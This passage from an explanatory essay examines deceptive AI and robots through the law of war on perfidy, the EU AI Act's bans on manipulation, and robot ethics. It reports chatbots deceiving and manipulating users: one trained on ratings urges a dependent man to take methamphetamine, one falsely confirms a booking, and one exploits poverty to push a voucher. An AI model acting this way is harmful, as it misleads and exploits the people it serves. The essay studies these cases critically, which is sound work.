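The 2026 article, which Velenczei co-wrote, reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the enemy's system has relied on the signal, in the sense that matters, if the signal caused it to do what the law requires when someone has protection. White and colleagues support this with what they call a compliance paradox. The more faithfully an army programs its machines to respect ambulances, the easier those machines are to exploit. If the law allowed this exploitation, armies would have a reason to build machines that ignore ambulances.

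The paradox is a strong argument that the law should cover machines, but a weaker one that Article 37 already does. In the scenario, the human defenders also relied on the classification, so a court might not need to decide whether software can believe anything, though it would if no human had been watching. A criminal court would probably be slower than a government to accept the functional reading. The International Criminal Court, for example, has to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and can't extend them by analogy.

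### Who would be responsible?

White and colleagues tie perfidy to the intentions of the people who design, deploy or direct a system. An engineer who adds medical codes to the machine's options, or an operator who approves their use, has the required intent if the purpose is to exploit the enemy's restraint in an attack. But a system could discover the tactic in training without anyone foreseeing it. Because Article 37 requires intent, this might not be perfidy, even if soldiers died just as they would have in a planned attack. White and colleagues leave open whether recklessness or foreseeability should be enough.

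A government could also pass off a planned tactic as an accident of learning. Disproving this would take access to the system, technical knowledge and evidence of earlier design choices. The excuse should be less convincing after the first incident, because an army that keeps using the system has seen what it does. It may not be convincing the first time either, because anyone who trains a machine to find the most trusted signal, without excluding protected ones, has good reason to expect it to use a protected one. One trained system can repeat the tactic across a fleet before anybody reads the logs.

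Human supervision makes both problems easier, because there is usually a person who holds the belief and a person who has the intent. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) says that armies generally use autonomous weapons away from civilians, against targets such as missiles and radars, and often under supervision. It warns that these limits are loosening and has called for new binding rules.

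### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Outside military use, two bans in the European Union's AI Act apply to deceptive systems. Article 5(1)(a) concerns manipulative and deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) concerns the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities.

| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
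| Method | Subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, and so causes a decision the person would not otherwise have made | Materially distorts it |
| Harm | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group, either actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm to that person or another person, either actual or reasonably likely |

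A system falls under a ban only if it meets every condition in that ban's column. Neither ban requires an intention to distort behaviour if the system has that effect.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, adding bans to Article 5 on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no changes to the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability.

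The Act doesn't apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains that a system loses this exemption if someone uses it for another purpose, such as policing, even temporarily. The Act also covers products sold for both military and civilian use. A company that sold banks the kind of triggers that GAMBiT tested on hackers would therefore have to consider Article 5. The triggers would probably be allowed, because wasting an intruder's time would hardly count as significant harm.

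These guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

### Chatbots that target persuadable users

The guidelines come close to describing the therapy chatbot that learned to encourage vulnerable users. Under the guidelines, Article 5(1)(a) covers a system that learns manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to, for example because training on human feedback rewards them. The experiment was legal because the Act exempts research before a product reaches the market. A company that released such a chatbot would need to show that the behaviour was merely incidental and that it had taken appropriate steps to prevent harm.

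The following assessments, made for this reference, apply the bans to three chatbots described earlier, as if they were on sale in the EU.

| Chatbot | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a man who depends on it to take methamphetamine | Probably prohibited | Unclear, since only his addiction might count as a disability |
| Says that a failed booking succeeded | Usually allowed, because the harm is small | Allowed, because it works on anyone |
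| Uses a customer's lack of money to sell a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund | Usually allowed, because the loss is $270 | Perhaps prohibited if the customer is destitute |

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities, but these don't include gullibility or overreliance on a chatbot. The guidelines also exclude loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, although Article 5(1)(a) may still cover a system that exploits it.

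A chatbot might also use a feature that merely correlates with vulnerability. Under the guidelines, targeting people by postcode can fall under Article 5(1)(b) if the postcode closely tracks poverty, but targeting them by phone brand does not. The chatbot that learned to target people who liked red would therefore fall outside that provision unless liking red correlated with age, disability or poverty, though Article 5(1)(a) could still apply.

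Selective targeting also makes it harder to decide whose behaviour the system has to distort. Authorities normally consider the average person in the group that the system affects. If a chatbot manipulates 2 percent of its users, the average user may notice nothing wrong. The guidelines let authorities consider specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised. The best evidence would probably come from testing the chatbot on pairs of users who differ only in the suspected cue. This would help show that the cue changed the chatbot's reply, but not that the reply changed what the user did.

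Personalised persuasion is not in itself illegal. The guidelines allow persuasion that is open about its aims and gives accurate information, and they treat a practice as prohibited only if it has a substantial effect on behaviour. Personal data made AI only slightly more persuasive in the large British experiments, so it would be hard to show that personalisation alone distorted anyone's behaviour. The case for a violation would be stronger if the system hid the aim of the conversation.

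Providers risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But there had been no enforcement actions under the Act when the Future of Privacy Forum began *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles on the bans. The Forum finds that the conditions set a high threshold and are partly subjective. Older laws may be more useful in ordinary cases. For example, EU consumer law prohibits misleading practices likely to change what an average consumer decides to buy. That prohibition fits the false booking and the voucher better than the bans do.

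### When may a robot deceive?

In *The Ethics of Robotic Deception*, Arkin sets out two views on whether robots may deceive people, without choosing between them. Kant held that lying is wrong whatever its results. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their results, might accept a robot deceiving a panicking person to get them out of danger, or a patient with dementia to keep them safe. Arkin notes that the intention in such cases is good, but asks whether that justifies giving robots the ability to deceive at all.

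Arkin found no guidelines for researchers in this field and suggested that roboticists or outsiders might have to impose some. Wagner and Arkin wanted professional societies to discuss the issue "proactively rather than reactively". Arkin later co-chaired a committee that drafted preliminary recommendations on deception for the engineers' association IEEE, as he reports in *Misdirection in Robot Teams*.

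The rescue example may make the results look better than they are, because it depends on the robot having judged the victim correctly. If the robot tells a calm person that the fire is out, that person may stay in the building. A robot that deceives people for their own good needs an accurate partner model at least as much as one that deceives them for gain.

In their 2017 chapter *White Lies on Silver Tongues*, Isaac and Bridewell argue that social robots need to be able to deceive. People constantly tell polite and comforting untruths, and a robot that couldn't would not fit in. Robots also have to understand deception to avoid being manipulated. Isaac and Bridewell think a robot should be judged morally by its ulterior motive, the goal that takes priority over the ordinary rules of conversation, rather than by whether each sentence is true.

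This works well for a robot with explicit goals, like Donald, the program that chose whether to lie about a car, but less well for the therapy chatbot, which learned from ratings. Its developers wanted good ratings, but that is not reliable evidence of the chatbot's motive. Neither is its written reasoning, which often presented harmful advice as good for the user.

In their 2021 article *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey start with the person deceived. They argue that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it, and that such deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. They worry particularly about robots that seem to understand or care, because people may trust them too much and leave them to look after children or frail older people. The EU's bans also depend on effects and harm and don't require intent.

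Danaher's 2020 article *Robot Betrayal* instead classifies deceptions by what they are about. A robot can give a false impression of the world outside it, for example by saying a road is closed when it is open. It can seem to have an ability or feeling that it lacks. Or it can hide an ability it has, as when a robot turns its camera away but keeps recording with another sensor. Danaher thinks people deserve special protection against this last kind because it is a form of betrayal.

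He also argues that seeming to have a feeling is not best understood as deception. That may be reasonable for feelings, since behaviour is our main evidence for them in people too, but it is less convincing for other abilities. The scarecrow robots in the patrol study looked as if they had sensors but had none, so an intruder who believed they did was wrong.

Danaher's idea of betrayal applies to partner models. A chatbot that quietly estimates how gullible its user is conceals something about itself, even if everything it says is true. The airline assistant with a secret instruction to sell vouchers does the same.

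### The duty-based objection

Kantians object to deception because it uses a person's mind as a tool. People can't agree to a plan that depends on their not knowing about it, so good results don't justify deceiving them. A robot has no duties, so on this view the duty not to deceive falls on the people who build and operate it. In similar language, the guidelines on the AI Act say that the bans protect people from becoming "mere tools for achieving certain ends".

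The strictest form of the objection rules out too much, since it would condemn a comforting lie in a burning building and perhaps a false trail in a war. In a less strict version, deception is wrong when it breaks a trust that the other person is entitled to have. Enemies don't expect honesty about where the robots are hiding, but they do have to trust white flags and ambulances. This explains the legal line between ruses and perfidy quite well. A utilitarian can draw the same line on the grounds that soldiers who learned to distrust ambulances would shoot at real ones.

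### Is it worse to choose a weak mark?

If deceiving someone is already wrong, choosing them for their weakness doesn't obviously make it worse. Targeting may even reduce the harm. Suppose a fraudster can contact 100 people. The trick works 90 percent of the time on ten of them and 10 percent of the time on the other 90. Each success is worth 10 to the fraudster, and each attempt costs 3, including the risk of getting caught.

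| Policy | People fooled | Fraudster's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alone | 0 | 0 |
| Tries everyone | 18 | −120 |
| Tries only the ten who are easy to persuade | 9 | +60 |

A fraudster who couldn't tell who was easy to fool would lose money by trying everyone, and so would leave them all alone. The ability to find the ten susceptible people makes the fraud worthwhile, so it accounts for all nine victims. This is true even though targeting the ten fools half as many people as trying everyone would, and leaves the ten no worse off than if everyone had been tried. People who build or sell the ability to find susceptible people therefore share responsibility for the harm, even if they never deceive anyone.

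Targeting someone because they are easy to deceive might be wrong in itself, apart from the amount of harm it causes. If two fraudsters each took £100 from a different pensioner, one picking his victim at random and the other picking his because she was confused, most people would probably judge the second more harshly, although the loss is the same. One explanation is that her confusion gave him a reason to take more care with her, and he treated it as an opportunity. Another is that his choice is only further evidence of his character. The example doesn't settle which explanation is right.

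The target's weakness can't be the whole explanation, because few people would blame an army for choosing to deceive an indecisive general. Any further wrong in choosing a susceptible target seems to depend on the deceiver already having a duty not to harm that target, such as a company's duty to its customers. This is also why the therapy chatbot's selectivity seems worse than that of a cyber defence that looks for loss-averse hackers.

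### Does an attacker have any right to the truth?

Defenders of decoys can reply that deceiving an attacker is different because an intruder has no right to be in the network or to receive accurate information about it, and can avoid the deception by leaving. This argument is persuasive for a fake password in a place no honest person would visit, but less persuasive when other people also receive the false signal.

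The more often honest users run into a decoy, the harder it is for its owner to claim that only attackers are deceived. In a real company, an employee who opened the wrong folder by accident might also see a fake warning like those in the Insider Attack Game, saying that an analyst was watching. Ghifiardi's fake key caught a legitimate AI agent.

The reply also doesn't justify every kind of deception. A soldier defending his country still may not fake a surrender to kill an invader, because other people's safety depends on that signal. A hospital that hid a decoy in a realistic safety alert would raise a similar concern, because staff might start to ignore real ones. It is also not always clear who is defending. The hide-and-seek robot protects itself from soldiers overrunning its base, but its side may have started the war. The law of war avoids this problem by giving both sides the same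 rules.

### Should researchers publish?

The case for publishing research on robot deception is that people can't resist a trick they don't understand. In *Misdirection and Counter-deception in Robot Teams*, Arkin presents his research on shill robots as a way to help robot teams cope with misdirection and counter it. His laboratory later designed guards against shills. Wagner and Arkin also assumed that others would develop deceptive robots anyway, and described their own work as drawing attention to the possibility.

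Some researchers on robot deception accepted that someone could use their methods for "nefarious purposes". Arkin told Fox News he worried that results might "leak outside the military domain", and in his paper on ethics he asks how anyone could make sure that they don't. He also says in *Misdirection in Robot Teams* that few researchers on robot deception have considered its ethical consequences.

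Whether publishing helps defenders depends on what researchers publish. A description of an attack is useful to defenders if they can do something about it, but a description of a defence may help attackers more. For example, the published account of the guards against shills also shows how to get past them. But defenders can't check a seller's claims about a decoy unless someone publishes the tests.

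The method in the hide-and-seek study is of little use to a criminal, since a simple lookup table would do the same job. A record of which customers are gullible, or of which noise an enemy's classifier mistakes for an ambulance, would be far more useful to a deceiver. Researchers could publish their methods and keep such data private, though this is harder if the partner model is built into a trained system, because releasing the system also releases the model.
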